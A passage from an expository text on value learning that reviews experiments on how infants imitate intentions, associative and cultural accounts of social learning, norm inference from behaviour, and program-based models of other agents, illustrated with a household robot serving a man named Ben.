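For a robot that works only for Ben, the literal reading is the better starting point. It loses little if he turns out to be teaching, and his lessons will still help it. The robot can also help him teach better by telling him what it currently believes, as the scouts did. This doesn't require it to guess how he reasons about robots. If Ben can say "soup", neither of them has to reason about what the spinach implies.

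The robot benefits from expecting Ben to teach when he can't easily explain what he wants, chooses fairly reliably and has a good idea of what the robot already knows. It would need evidence of this from Ben himself. If he has agreed to it, the robot could compare what he does when he knows it is watching with what he does when he thinks it is switched off. If he picks up the anchovies and shakes his head only when the robot is there, he is probably teaching.

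The supermarket's robot has a stronger reason to model what Ben thinks of it, because taking his choices literally will mislead it whenever he bluffs. But a seller that recognizes his bluffs learns mainly that some of his choices carry no information. If the supermarket wanted to know what he likes to serve him better, it would probably learn more by promising not to use the answer against him, as long as he had reason to believe the promise.

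## How children use intentions when they imitate

Small children learn a great deal by watching people, long before anyone can explain much to them. If they do this by working out what an adult is trying to do, then these very good learners use the goals level of modelling, though a machine might manage by other means. But if children do just as well by attending to objects and movements, then human learning gives less reason to think that learning from demonstration requires a theory of mind.

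Demonstrations that go wrong are a good test, because a learner that copies a failed attempt will fail too.

### Acts that nobody finished

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 18-month-olds with five toys that his laboratory had built, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard at both ends. Another was a box with a sunken button that sounded a buzzer when pushed with a stick. The others involved hanging a loop on a prong, lowering beads into a cylinder, and fitting a square with a hole over a peg.

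He divided forty children into four groups. The first group watched an adult complete the act three times with each toy. The second watched the adult try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. The adult didn't say that anything had gone wrong or look disappointed. The third group saw the adult handle the toys in other ways, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell together, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

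Children who had seen only failures produced the intended act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it completed and 20% and 24% for the other two groups. The children who had seen failures also needed little trial and error. They took about five seconds on average to produce the act, and eight of the ten did so with the first toy.

A clone trained on these demonstrations would have learned to drop the loop beside the prong. The children did something more useful, but with some toys they could have done so without thinking about what the adult wanted. The three misses with the stick fell on different sides of the button, so a child who aimed somewhere between them would have come close to the button. The dumbbell offered no such clue, because it looked the same after every attempt.

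Meltzoff's second experiment used only the dumbbell. Thirty children watched a person's hand slip off it, and thirty watched a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements. Of the children who watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Both groups watched almost continuously, and neither display seemed to frighten them. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds already understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

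Another possibility is that children learn anything more readily from a person than from a machine. A third group that watched the machine succeed would have helped to test this. If children copied a machine's successes but didn't complete its failures, the difference would be much more likely to depend on intention. Oddly, the machine group did no better than children who had received no hint. In the first experiment, six of the twenty children in the two control groups had pulled the dumbbell apart.

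### Do the toys suggest the act?

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, argued that a failed attempt might simply draw a child's attention to what can be done with the objects. When the adult picks up the two parts that matter, such as a loop and a prong, and brings them close together, the child might see from their shapes how they could fit.

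Huang and colleagues copied Meltzoff's toys and added two new kinds of demonstration. In one, children saw the beads lying beside the cylinder, then a screen, then the beads inside the cylinder, but never saw anybody move them. In the other, the adult held the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and put them back. Each group again had ten children. The table shows the percentage of trials in which children produced the target act within 20 seconds. Meltzoff's results are in the first column, and those of Huang and colleagues are in the other two.

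| What the children saw | 18-month-olds | 19-month-olds | 17-month-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76 | 76 | 70 |
| Failed attempts | 80 | 54 | 44 |
| Only the start and the result | – | 48 | 39 |
| The parts held close together | – | – | 48 |
| Other handling of the toys | 20 | 25 | – |
| No demonstration | 24 | – | – |

Huang and colleagues also recorded what each child did first. The 19-month-olds who had seen the completed act began with it in 60% of trials. Those who had seen failed attempts did so in 32%, not reliably more than the 26% for children who had seen only the start and the result. If the children knew what the adult had been trying to do, it is hard to see why they so often did something else first. They may have found out what the toys could do by playing with them.

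Some children also found their own way to sound the buzzer, pressing the button with a finger instead of the stick. Among those who had only heard the buzzer from behind a screen, this was clearly emulation, which means reproducing a result without copying the movements.

These results count against Meltzoff less than they seem to. With ten children in each group, the comparisons could reliably detect only large differences. Among the 19-month-olds, the children who saw the start and the result did not differ reliably from those who saw failed attempts, but they didn't differ reliably from those who saw irrelevant handling either. Seeing the result also showed children the outcome that the failed-attempt group had to work out.

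Holding the parts together is a better control because it never reveals the result, and children who saw this did about as well as those who saw failed attempts. But an adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds looks as if he is about to hang it there, so a child could infer an intention from that too.

Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated Meltzoff's test in 1999. After watching failed attempts, their 18-month-olds produced the target act in 72% of trials, while 12-month-olds seldom did. Huang and colleagues report that seeing only the end result helped much less than seeing failures in this study, unlike in their own. They suggest that children need to see the starting state as well as the end result. The age difference fits either account, because older children know more about both people and loops and prongs.

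Inverse planning uses both kinds of knowledge anyway, because it starts from a prior over goals, in which hanging a loop on a prong is more likely than dropping it on the table. Huang and colleagues show that this prior could account for much of what the children did. It explains the dumbbell result less well, because a machine that made nearly the same movements had so little effect on the children.

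### The forehead and the lamp

A failed attempt shows a child what someone is trying to do but not how to do it. In a well-known experiment, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) instead showed 14-month-olds a method that worked but was a strange one to choose. An adult turned on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Some infants could see that her hands were free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants received the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free tried the head touch, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

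The researchers' explanation is that infants expect people to choose sensible means to their goals. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have some reason, so the method may be worth copying. If her hands are busy, she has to use her head, and an infant with free hands doesn't need to copy her. Similarly, if Ben shuts the fridge with his elbow because he is carrying shopping, a robot with an empty gripper shouldn't learn to use its elbow. This reasoning requires the learner to identify a person's goal and understand something about the obstacles to it, but not to attribute beliefs to the person.

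A learner without this understanding could show the same pattern. A clone's training data is most useful in situations like those it was collected in, and an infant with free hands is in much the same situation as an adult with free hands, but not an adult holding a blanket. A learner that copied only people in its own situation would therefore also copy the head touch more often when the adult's hands were free.

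In 2011, Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering, who had worked on the original study, proposed an explanation of this kind, which they call motor resonance. Watching an action activates the infant's own way of performing it, but only if the postures match. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean towards the lamp. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) summarises the tests. Infants copied most often when the adult's hands rested on the table, even if she was holding a ball in each. They copied less when she held her hands in the air, although she could easily have used them. In a later version, infants could lean towards the lamp without supporting themselves, and the difference between free and covered hands disappeared.

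Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, thought the blanket might simply distract infants. An adult suddenly wrapping herself up is unusual, so infants may look at the blanket and miss what she does with her head. The researchers first repeated the original conditions and got much the same result, with 10 of 14 infants copying her when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they weren't.

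The researchers then changed how distracting each scene was. In one new condition, the adult put the blanket on at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with her feet, so the infants had time to get used to the blanket. Her hands were still busy when she touched the lamp, but 11 of 15 infants copied her. In the other condition, her hands were free but two boxes with red smiley faces stood beside her, and 8 of 15 infants copied her. That rate fell between the two original rates and did not differ reliably from either.

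The long warm-up is a serious problem for the original explanation, since these infants had more time than any others to notice that the adult couldn't use her hands. It is a problem for motor resonance too, because her hands weren't on the table. Beisert and colleagues say the warm-up rules out reasoning about rational action. That may be too strong, because after several minutes of ball games without hands, infants could have thought that not using hands was part of the game.

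Distraction by a blanket also can't explain every finding. In a version for 12-month-olds, an adult used an unusual method either because a barrier blocked the usual one or because she chose to, and the infants copied her more often when she had a choice. Two of Beisert's co-authors, Zmyj and Daum, had reported in 2009 that 12-month-olds copied selectively when the researchers tied the adult's hands to the table, but not when they only covered her hands.

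Heimann and colleagues tried to replicate the original finding with 63 children, some in a laboratory and some at home or at day care. Of the children who had seen the hands free, 46% copied the head touch, the same percentage as among those who had seen the hands covered. A sample this small is compatible with a true difference of up to about 25 percentage points, but the original difference was 48 points.

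The procedures differed. The adult didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she had a blanket around her. They also got the lamp after ten minutes to half an hour instead of a week. Still, her covered hands were plainly unavailable, whatever the reason, and an infant who reasoned about constraints should have been able to take that into account.

Heimann and colleagues also describe a replication that did find the original pattern, with 65% of infants copying the action when the adult's hands were free and 24% when they weren't. The pattern was much weaker when the adult neither looked at the infants nor spoke to them, which fits the theory of natural pedagogy. If that theory is right, what infants learn from a demonstration may depend on whether they think it is meant for them.

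Infants don't always copy the way an adult freely chooses to do something. *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence* reports that infants of about the same age hit a cup with their hands after watching an adult hit it with her elbow while her hands were free. The study had no condition in which her hands were busy, so it didn't test whether that would have mattered.

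Researchers have found the same selective pattern in chimpanzees raised by people and in pet dogs. Beisert and colleagues take this as a reason to look for a simpler mechanism, and others have proposed one for the dogs. The head touch is weaker evidence for reasoning about goals than the failed attempts are, because several simpler accounts also predict the selective copying that infants often show. However, none of these accounts fits all the results.

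### Copying what serves no purpose

The infants who copied the head touch also pressed the lamp with their hands, so they knew an easier way to light it. A learner interested only in the light would not have needed the head touch. In a more extreme case, which psychologists call overimitation, people copy steps that visibly do nothing towards the result.

Meltzoff found something similar by accident. The adult in his third group was only meant to handle the toys for as long as the other adults did. He pushed the ends of the dumbbell together, which had no effect, or slid the plastic square along the base on its edge. Nine of the ten children copied at least one of these acts, and on average they copied 2.6 out of five. Only two of the thirty children in the other groups did any of them. Huang and colleagues used replicas of the same toys and counted each child's first two actions. They found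 such copying in only about 10% of trials. They see this as a problem for Meltzoff, because the adult intended these acts too, so a child who reproduces what people intend should have copied them.

A child could copy a useless step for at least three reasons. She may wrongly believe that it contributes to the result, because adults usually know what they are doing. She may take it as the proper way to do the thing, as when people learn to hold a fork. Or she may want to be like the adult, or to be liked. These reasons involve different amounts of mind-reading. She only has to notice what people do to follow a custom, while trusting an adult's expertise may involve some idea of what the adult knows.

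Some evidence suggests that infants connect copying with liking. Powell and Spelke (2018) showed animations to infants aged four to five and a half months, who expected a character that imitated another to approach it. Liberman and colleagues (2018) reported that 16-month-olds expected two people who turned on a light in the same way to get along. These studies concern what infants expect of others, so they don't show why infants themselves copy.

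Any learner that quickly sees what an action is for may be worse at copying it. *The direct perception hypothesis* discusses an experiment in which chimpanzees watched others that researchers had trained to beg for food with a new gesture. The observers kept begging with an open hand. According to the paper, they saw at once that the trained animals were begging, and because they understood the goal, the details of the gesture didn't matter to them.

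This is a risk for a robot that learns values. Suppose Ben lays out two napkins every evening and uses one. A robot that infers the goal of supper and reaches it in its own way will leave out the second napkin. Laying it out may be a pointless habit, or it may be how his family always did it, in which case he would miss it more than the anchovies. A robot that simply copied him would get this right without understanding it. One that inferred his goals could also get it right, but it would have to consider that the second napkin might be one of them.

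### Goals come early, and beliefs are in dispute

None of the imitation experiments requires children to think about beliefs. Meltzoff chose to study intentions partly because they are closer to desires than to beliefs, and he cites evidence that children recognise that other people can want different things from them before they recognise that other people can believe different things. Phillips (2002) cites a 1997 study by Repacholi and Gopnik as evidence that children aged one and a half to two reason about intentions. That study tested whether children offer people the food those people like. It is closer to value learning than the imitation tests are, because a child who assumed that everyone shared her tastes would sometimes offer the wrong food.

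Within their first year, infants also begin to look toward a person's goal before the person reaches it. Zimmer describes recent work on this in a 2025 dissertation, including studies in many laboratories in which toddlers anticipated a character's goal in a game of hide-and-seek. The character's starting point and destination changed from trial to trial, so the children couldn't just learn a path. Some took part at home through a webcam, which gave noisier data but still showed the effect.

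Infants look longer at things that surprise them, but also at things that only look new. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed the research and concluded that surprise and visual novelty each have a separate effect. A long look can therefore be evidence of what an infant expects, provided the experimenters have controlled for how different the scenes look.

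Researchers are much less sure when children begin to understand beliefs. The traditional view is that they understand false beliefs at around four, when they can say where someone with a false belief will look for an object. Kaltefleiter (2022) describes how tests that measured where children looked, instead of asking them, then seemed to show this understanding at a much younger age. Later attempts to replicate several of those findings failed.

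ManyBabies 2, a large collaboration of laboratories, therefore started with something easier than false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) asked whether people distinguish a character who knows where something is from one who doesn't, in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. A viewer who tracks what the character knows should look ahead to one place when the character knows where to go, and should have no clear preference when the character doesn't.

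The 703 adults behaved like this, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. The toddlers looked ahead to the expected place when the character knew where to go, but they looked there even more when she didn't. They may have expected her to go where the target was, whatever she knew. Ben's goals-only robot similarly assumed that he knew what was in the tin.

Zimmer thinks the stimuli may explain why the toddlers didn't distinguish knowledge from ignorance, perhaps because the timing differed between conditions or the task was too demanding. Other experiments have found that children in their second year respond to what people know. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or only failed to show it. Either way, the result makes earlier claims about false beliefs harder to accept, since a child who can't tell knowledge from ignorance in a simple scene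 is unlikely to recognize a false belief in a similar one.

Some findings point the other way. Toddlers expect a person's reaches to depend on which pictures he can see, although in the same line of research they didn't account for how a picture looked to him when it looked different to them. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judge a character by her intentions even when a false belief about where a toy is stops her from helping. That would be an impressive ability for a value learner, because the character's behaviour and its outcome are both misleading. But later attempts to replicate several other early findings about false beliefs failed, so this one needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

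The change also shows in how children respond to words like "know" and "think". Zimmer found that children of 27 and 36 months looked first at a speaker who was said to "know" where something was, rather than one who only "thought" so. Their preference reversed a few seconds later, when a narrator asked them where it was, and it is unclear why. By four or five, children can infer knowledge from behaviour. They judge that someone who can say what is in a container without checking probably knows more than someone who has to look.

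Children probably spend a couple of years learning from people whose goals they understand well but whose beliefs they understand shakily at best. They can still learn a lot because the adults around them usually have accurate beliefs. Those adults also talk to them, correct them and choose what to show them, so a toddler's success doesn't mean that a robot with the same limited understanding could learn as much just by watching. It does suggest that a learner can put off modelling beliefs for quite some time if its demonstrators are mostly right.

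## Social and moral learning without mind-reading

Toddlers who don't yet understand beliefs well may still need to understand goals to learn from others, though some psychologists doubt even that. These psychologists think people learn many things from one another the way they learn that dark clouds bring rain, by noticing which things occur together.

### Learning by association

Heyes argues in *What's Social About Social Learning?* (2012) that learners use the same process, associative learning, whether the information comes from someone else's behaviour or their own experience. This process links events in memory, so that one event comes to call up or suppress the thought of another. Heyes distinguishes three kinds of social learning, each with a counterpart in ordinary conditioning.

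- Stimulus enhancement. Seeing another animal handle an object makes the observer more interested in it. Monkeys that watch another monkey handle one object in a cluttered array tend to touch that object themselves.
- Observational conditioning. The observer links two things that it sees together. Monkeys that see a snake and a frightened monkey at the same time later avoid snakes.
- Observational learning. The observer links an action to a situation or a result. A guest who sees his host shut a cupboard with her foot may start doing the same.

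None of these requires the observer to know what anyone wanted or believed. The watching monkey can treat the other monkey's fear as an unpleasant event that came with a snake.

If animals had evolved a special mechanism for learning from others, solitary species should lack it. Red-footed tortoises are solitary, but four of them got around a fence to reach food after watching a trained tortoise do it. Four others that tried without a demonstration all failed. A survey of 62 primate species also found that species good at learning from others tended to be good at learning by themselves. But the tortoise study tested only eight animals, and neither result identifies the mechanism.

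Better evidence comes from social learning that shows features typical of conditioning. Rats develop a taste for foods that they have smelled on another rat's breath. If a rat has already smelled marjoram this way several times and then smells marjoram and cinnamon together, it learns less about the cinnamon. Similarly, when a light and a tone are paired with a shock and one of them already predicts it, a rat learns less about the other.

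People show a similar pattern when they copy hand movements. Heyes thinks we can copy an opening hand because we have spent years watching our own hands as we move them. People who practise closing a hand whenever they see one open do lose their automatic tendency to copy. They lose less of it if they also make the same movements when no hand is in view, because what they see is then a weaker predictor of what they do.

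Following rules about whom to copy, and when, is closer to learning a value than copying a hand movement is. People and animals behave as if they followed several such rules, including "copy the majority" and "copy when uncertain". Heyes points out that conditioning could produce these too. Associations grow stronger with repeated exposure, so a learner will tend to pick up whatever most others do. It also learns faster when outcomes are unpredictable, which would lead it to copy more when uncertain, and when an action comes with a reward, which would lead it to copy successful individuals.

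Suppose a robot adds half a point to a tin's score each time it sees a shopper take that tin, then chooses by the noisily rational formula with β at 1. After three shoppers have taken tuna and one has taken anchovies, tuna is one point ahead and the robot takes it 73% of the time. After six and two, tuna is two points ahead and the robot takes it 88% of the time, although the majority is still three to one. The robot follows the majority without a rule about majorities or a model of why shoppers like tuna.

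This makes it hard to tell from behaviour which rule a learner is using. Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018), in *Social Learning Strategies*, add that a pattern in a group doesn't necessarily match the strategies of its members. Everyone in an office might eat at the same cafe because each follows the boss there. Heyes (2016), in *Blackboxing*, complains that behavioural ecologists and economists have studied what such strategies achieve while ignoring the psychology behind them.

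The associative account works best for animals. Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *A new computational theory of social learning in animals*, found that a model combining association with inborn tendencies could account for most kinds of social learning in nonhuman animals. For people, Heyes herself allows for more than association. In *Who Knows?*, she proposes a dual-system account in which some strategies are metacognitive, meaning that they involve thinking about thinking. Her definition of social learning also leaves out teaching and language, through which people learn many of their values.

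### Learning through another person

In *Cultural learning*, Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993) had accepted that much human learning is of these simple kinds. When a mother cracks a nut with a stone, she draws her child's attention to both objects, and the child can work out the rest alone. But they argued that people also learn in a way that other animals don't, by seeing a situation from another person's perspective. This lets people copy so faithfully that a group can keep each improvement and build on it.

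Their example is a child who watches an adult open a jar. If she learns only that the lid comes off, and removes it in her own way, she has learned about jars. If she makes twisting movements without pressing on the lid, she has copied the adult without understanding him. She learns culturally when she twists the lid in order to open the jar, which requires her to understand what he was trying to do.

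On this theory, children learn in new ways as they come to understand people better. In their first year they begin to see people as having intentions, and can learn by imitation. At about four they understand that people have thoughts and beliefs, and can take in an adult's instructions and later use them to guide themselves. At about six they can also think about what one person thinks another is thinking, and can work something out together with a child their own age.

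The argument for needing intentions at the first stage is that the child must work out which parts of a demonstration are relevant. When an adult throws a toy aeroplane overhand, the child has to decide whether "overhand" is part of the lesson. Tomasello and colleagues say that she can't do so without some idea of what the adult is perceiving and intending. An associative learner could find that the plane flies either way, but only after seeing enough throws. Infants can copy a new action after one or a few demonstrations, so association seems too slow unless the child already knows a good deal about throwing things.

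*Cultural Learning Redux* (Tomasello, 2016) reviews later evidence, including a 1998 experiment by Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello in which young children watched an adult perform one deliberate and one accidental action in the same sequence. The children copied the deliberate action much more often. An associative learner could do the same if accidents look or sound different, for example because people seem surprised by them. An experiment in which the accident looks smooth and the deliberate action looks clumsy would help test this.

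Another experiment, which doesn't involve imitation, is harder to explain by association. An adult asks a child for an object without making clear which one she means. One is right in front of the adult and another is on a far table. If the adult's hands are free, the child takes her to mean the far one, since she could have picked up the near one herself. The child doesn't assume this if the adult's hands are full. The child might have learned that people with free hands usually ask for distant things, but a child who worked out why the adult needs help would reach the same answer with less practice.

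Tomasello also describes learning that seems to need less mind-reading and concerns values more directly. Three-year-olds who learn that people play a game differently at two tables will stop a puppet that plays the wrong way for its table, with protests like "You can't do it like that!" Five-year-olds like someone who enforces a rule, even aggressively, more than someone who lets a violation pass. A child can learn and insist on such a rule without knowing what any of the players want.

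Tomasello's explanation is that children want to belong to the group. He reports that three-year-olds protest more when the offender belongs to their own group, presumably because the offender ought to know better. If so, the children are thinking about what the offender knows. Alternatively, they may have seen adults correct members of their own group more often, in which case they need not think about what the offender knows.

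The two sides also disagree about where imitation comes from. In *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, Heyes (2017) accepts that people have special mechanisms for passing on culture, but says either genes or culture could have specialised them. Tomasello replies that the basic skills must come first, since they make culture possible. He cites a study in which one-year-olds in three very different cultures showed these skills at similar ages. This counts against a large role for local customs but not against Heyes's account of hand movements, because babies everywhere can watch their own hands.

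### Picking up an expert's values by following her

Simple copying would be a poor way to learn values if it could pass on only movements. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether it can pass on more. Their learners searched a 10-by-10 maze with four special places worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. They had 20 rounds, and an expert that had already practised for 120 rounds searched alongside them for the first ten.

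The learners did not infer what the expert wanted or knew. Some were drawn towards the expert's location, and others added a bonus to each action they saw it take. Half of each kind could learn a map of the maze and plan with it, while the other half could only form habits.

Learners that gave bonuses did as well as the expert while it was present, with or without a map, and continued to do so after it left. Learners that followed the expert without a map saw their performance collapse when it left, and they did worse than learners that had always been alone. Those that followed it with a map kept improving and eventually overtook the rest. All the social learners except the followers without a map ended up estimating the value of each action more like the expert than solitary learners did. The social learners with maps also ended up with maps more like the expert's.

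When the researchers swapped two rewards, the learners that had given bonuses did worse at first because some bonuses now led them to the wrong place. All the learners with maps recovered.

So a learner can acquire something like an expert's values and beliefs without attributing values or beliefs to the expert. But these learners collected the rewards themselves, and a place worth 75 points to the expert was also worth 75 to them. Copying only had to bring them to the right places, where they could learn from their own experience. Ben's robot can't check its choices this way because it doesn't eat. A child who follows her parents to an ice-cream van, however, can find out for herself why they went, and she probably likes much of what they like.

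Keßler and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation also had no learner that inferred the expert's goals. Such a learner might have needed fewer rounds, more computation, or both.

### When to copy and when to infer

People seem able to learn in several ways, and *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) proposes that human social learning is powerful because people switch between these ways and combine the results. A related commentary, *Representational exchange in social learning* (Vélez, Wu and Cushman), describes a trade-off between how much computation is required and how flexibly the learner can use the result.

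A new colleague who sees Ben walk past a sandwich bar to a noodle shop every lunchtime could learn from him in at least three ways.

- She could copy his action and go where he goes. This takes almost no thought, but if the noodle shop is shut she has learned nothing about where else to eat.
- She could copy his valuation and think better of noodle shops. This costs little more, and she can now pick another noodle shop in another street. It will mislead her if Ben likes chilli and she doesn't.
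- She could infer his beliefs. Perhaps he likes sandwiches but thinks the queue is too long. She has to consider several possible combinations of tastes and beliefs, and what Ben would do under each. In return, she knows that the sandwich bar may be worth trying at three o'clock.

There is some evidence that people use the second method. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) concludes from experiments that seeing somebody choose an option works like a small reward for choosing it oneself. Keßler and colleagues based their bonus on this idea. Participants in the 2020 experiments saw only which option the other person chose, not her movements, so the result applies better to watching what Ben buys than to watching him cook.

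Brain imaging also suggests that people learn from others in more than one way. According to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, people learn both from the rewards that others receive and from the actions they take, and the two depend on different parts of the prefrontal cortex. The first kind of learning involves an error signal when someone's reward is larger or smaller than the observer expected, and the second involves one when the person does something unexpected. This difference doesn't by itself show what makes people rely on one or the other.

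Given this trade-off, copying seems to work well when the demonstrator is competent and the learner faces the same options. Inferring the demonstrator's goal becomes worth the effort when the options keep changing but the goal stays the same, because a copied choice soon goes out of date. If the goal keeps changing too, each inference is useful only briefly. The new colleague would do well to follow Ben for her first week, then try to work out his reasons when the noodle shop closes.

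It also means that people who can infer others' goals and beliefs may often not do so. Nobody knows how much adults use this ability when they learn values from each other, so their success is weaker evidence that a theory of mind is required than it first appears.

### What autism can and can't show

Some autistic people find it hard to work out what others believe, so researchers have treated autism as a test of whether social and moral learning depends on this ability. In 1993, Tomasello and colleagues reviewed what was known about how autistic children understand and learn from other people. They found "something acultural about their learning and social lives" and took this as support for their own theory.

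This is a broad generalization about a very varied group. Many autistic people pass false-belief tests, and many have strong moral convictions and know the customs around them well. A child may also fail a test because she has trouble with its language or social setting. A difference between group averages is therefore weak evidence of what any one person can infer.

Even where autistic children do learn less from watching people, the two theories can explain it equally well. Tomasello and colleagues would say that the children have trouble taking another person's perspective. On Heyes's account, learning is social because of the learner's attention to others, so a child who looks at people less would learn less from them even if she could read their minds perfectly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure where children look as well as what they understand.

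Moral judgements are a sharper test, because some require more understanding of other people's minds than others. A child who sees one boy hit another and make him cry can learn from the crying that hitting is wrong. She can also learn that hitting differs from talking in class, which upsets nobody and becomes acceptable if the teacher allows it. She needs to notice distress, and perhaps to care about it, but she doesn't have to know what either boy believed.

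Suppose Ben serves a guest a sauce with peanuts in it, not knowing about her allergy. To judge him fairly, an observer must consider his ignorance. An observer who looks only at the harm would blame him as if he had meant it. One who has learned the rule that accidents are excusable might judge this case correctly without much thought about Ben's beliefs, but would struggle if Ben should have asked about allergies.

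If people who have trouble with false beliefs make the first kind of judgement in the usual way, basic moral learning doesn't require the beliefs level. This wouldn't show that they lack a theory of mind altogether, since they may still understand goals, which is where the scale starts. Nor would it show that a machine could learn the same things from demonstrations alone, because a child who learns that hitting is wrong has also felt pain and heard many explanations from adults. If the same people judged accidents differently from others, that would suggest that beliefs matter for applying moral rules to hard cases. Those who judged accidents as others do might have learned another way to reach the same verdict.

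### Learning the rule instead of the reward

The children who corrected the puppet had learned a norm. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that machines should also sometimes infer norms from behaviour, rather than inferring a reward function. They write norms in a logic with terms for time, such as "always", "next" and "until".

The program finds norms by comparing candidate formulas. For each one, it estimates how many moments it would have to delete from the recording for the person to have obeyed the rule throughout. It then makes the same estimate for an agent acting at random. A good norm is short, and the person breaks it much less than the random agent does. If Ben never wears shoes in the kitchen, "no shoes in the kitchen" scores well, because a random agent would often break it. A rule that nobody can break, such as "never walk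 through walls", scores badly because it doesn't distinguish Ben from the random agent.

Kasenberg and colleagues' main example is about consent. A robot should care for a sick person from when she asks for care until she says to stop, and then leave her alone until she asks again. Most of the time she says nothing, so the robot has to remember her last request. The researchers had a program demonstrate this behaviour and gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. In 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing between 30% and 70% of the time. They attribute these errors to the robot's lack of memory, since a standard reward function depends only on the present situation.

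The example doesn't quite support this diagnosis. The robot's description of the present includes whether it just gave care, so it could follow the norm by obeying any new request and otherwise repeating its last action. The algorithm seems to have failed because it scored situations rather than actions. In this simulation, what happens next depends only on whether the robot gives care, not on what the person said before, so any such score favours the same action in every situation. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time, much as the experiment found. A reward function that scored each action in each situation could have represented the right behaviour.

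The broader argument is still good. If the robot had no record of its last action, it would need a memory, and the designers would have to know in advance what it should remember. Kasenberg and colleagues say knowing this is nearly the same as already knowing the norm. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz also argue that ethical judgement depends on how events unfold over time and on what might have happened instead, which simple models of behaviour leave out.

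But Kasenberg and colleagues say only that their method could learn the consent norm in principle, and that the search would take a long time in practice. They don't report that it learned the norm. They tested the method on demonstrators that followed random rewards in a small grid, with no norms. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that obeyed the inferred "norms" collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

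A robot that follows a norm of consent could respect a person's wishes without guessing at them, because it only has to act on what she last said. This is an advantage over a robot that overrides what she says with its own judgment. It would still need to model her beliefs in some cases, such as when she agrees to care because she has mistaken the robot for her nurse.

It is debatable whether norm inference counts as learning without mind-reading. Kasenberg and colleagues compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. They say that inferring a norm means ascribing an objective to the person. That would put norm inference at the goals level, though a norm can also be just a compact description of what somebody does.

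If Ben always sits in the same chair, a robot can't tell from that alone whether he has a habit or there is a rule that the chair is his. Correction is better evidence. If he objects when a guest sits there, the robot can conclude that the chair matters to him, and it can notice the objection without a detailed model of his mind. But people also enforce bad rules. Olson, a researcher at Northwestern University, argues that systems that learn norms only from what people do or say depend on luck, because their norms will be ethical only if their examples are. He wants designers to build in some basic moral limits.

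### Treating people as if they ran scripts

Much everyday behaviour is so regular that an observer hardly needs to think about the person. A driver can expect a waiting pedestrian to cross when the light turns green without knowing where she is heading. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system based on this idea. From a record of somebody's actions, a language model writes many short Python programs that might have produced them. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and runs the most probable ones to predict the next actions.

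Because people are less regular than programs, ROTE allows for a small chance ε that the person does something other than what the program predicts. Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. Each step that a program predicts correctly has a probability of 0.9, and each one it gets wrong has a probability of 0.02. A program that predicts all five steps correctly scores 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while one that misses a single step scores 0.9⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 0.013. If the two programs were equally likely at the start, the first is now 45 times as likely as the second.

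Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a behaviour clone, with a language model that predicted actions directly, and with AutoToM, the inverse-planning system that did well on stories about what people believe. They used a grid world where agents patrol or move coloured blocks, and a simulated household where an AI agent does chores. ROTE predicted the next action more accurately than all three in both settings, by as much as 50%. It also did best when an agent moved to a new grid, where it reused the programs it had already written. It was much faster at long predictions, because running a program takes far less computing than querying a language model at every step.

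Ten participants acted out ten routines in the grid world, and 25 others tried to predict what a person would do next. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as those 25 people. It was better at mechanical routines, such as moving in an L-shape, while people were better at predicting the actions of someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

The comparison favoured scripts in some ways. The researchers had scripted the grid-world agents and instructed the human players to follow the same scripts. AutoToM also ran on fairly small language models, whereas its designers had used GPT-4o. In the household, ROTE did worse when the researchers forced it to describe the agent as a strict set of states and transitions, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better. Some of the scripts contained goals anyway, since one can infer a good deal about an agent's goal from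 a program that searches for every green block and plans a route to it.

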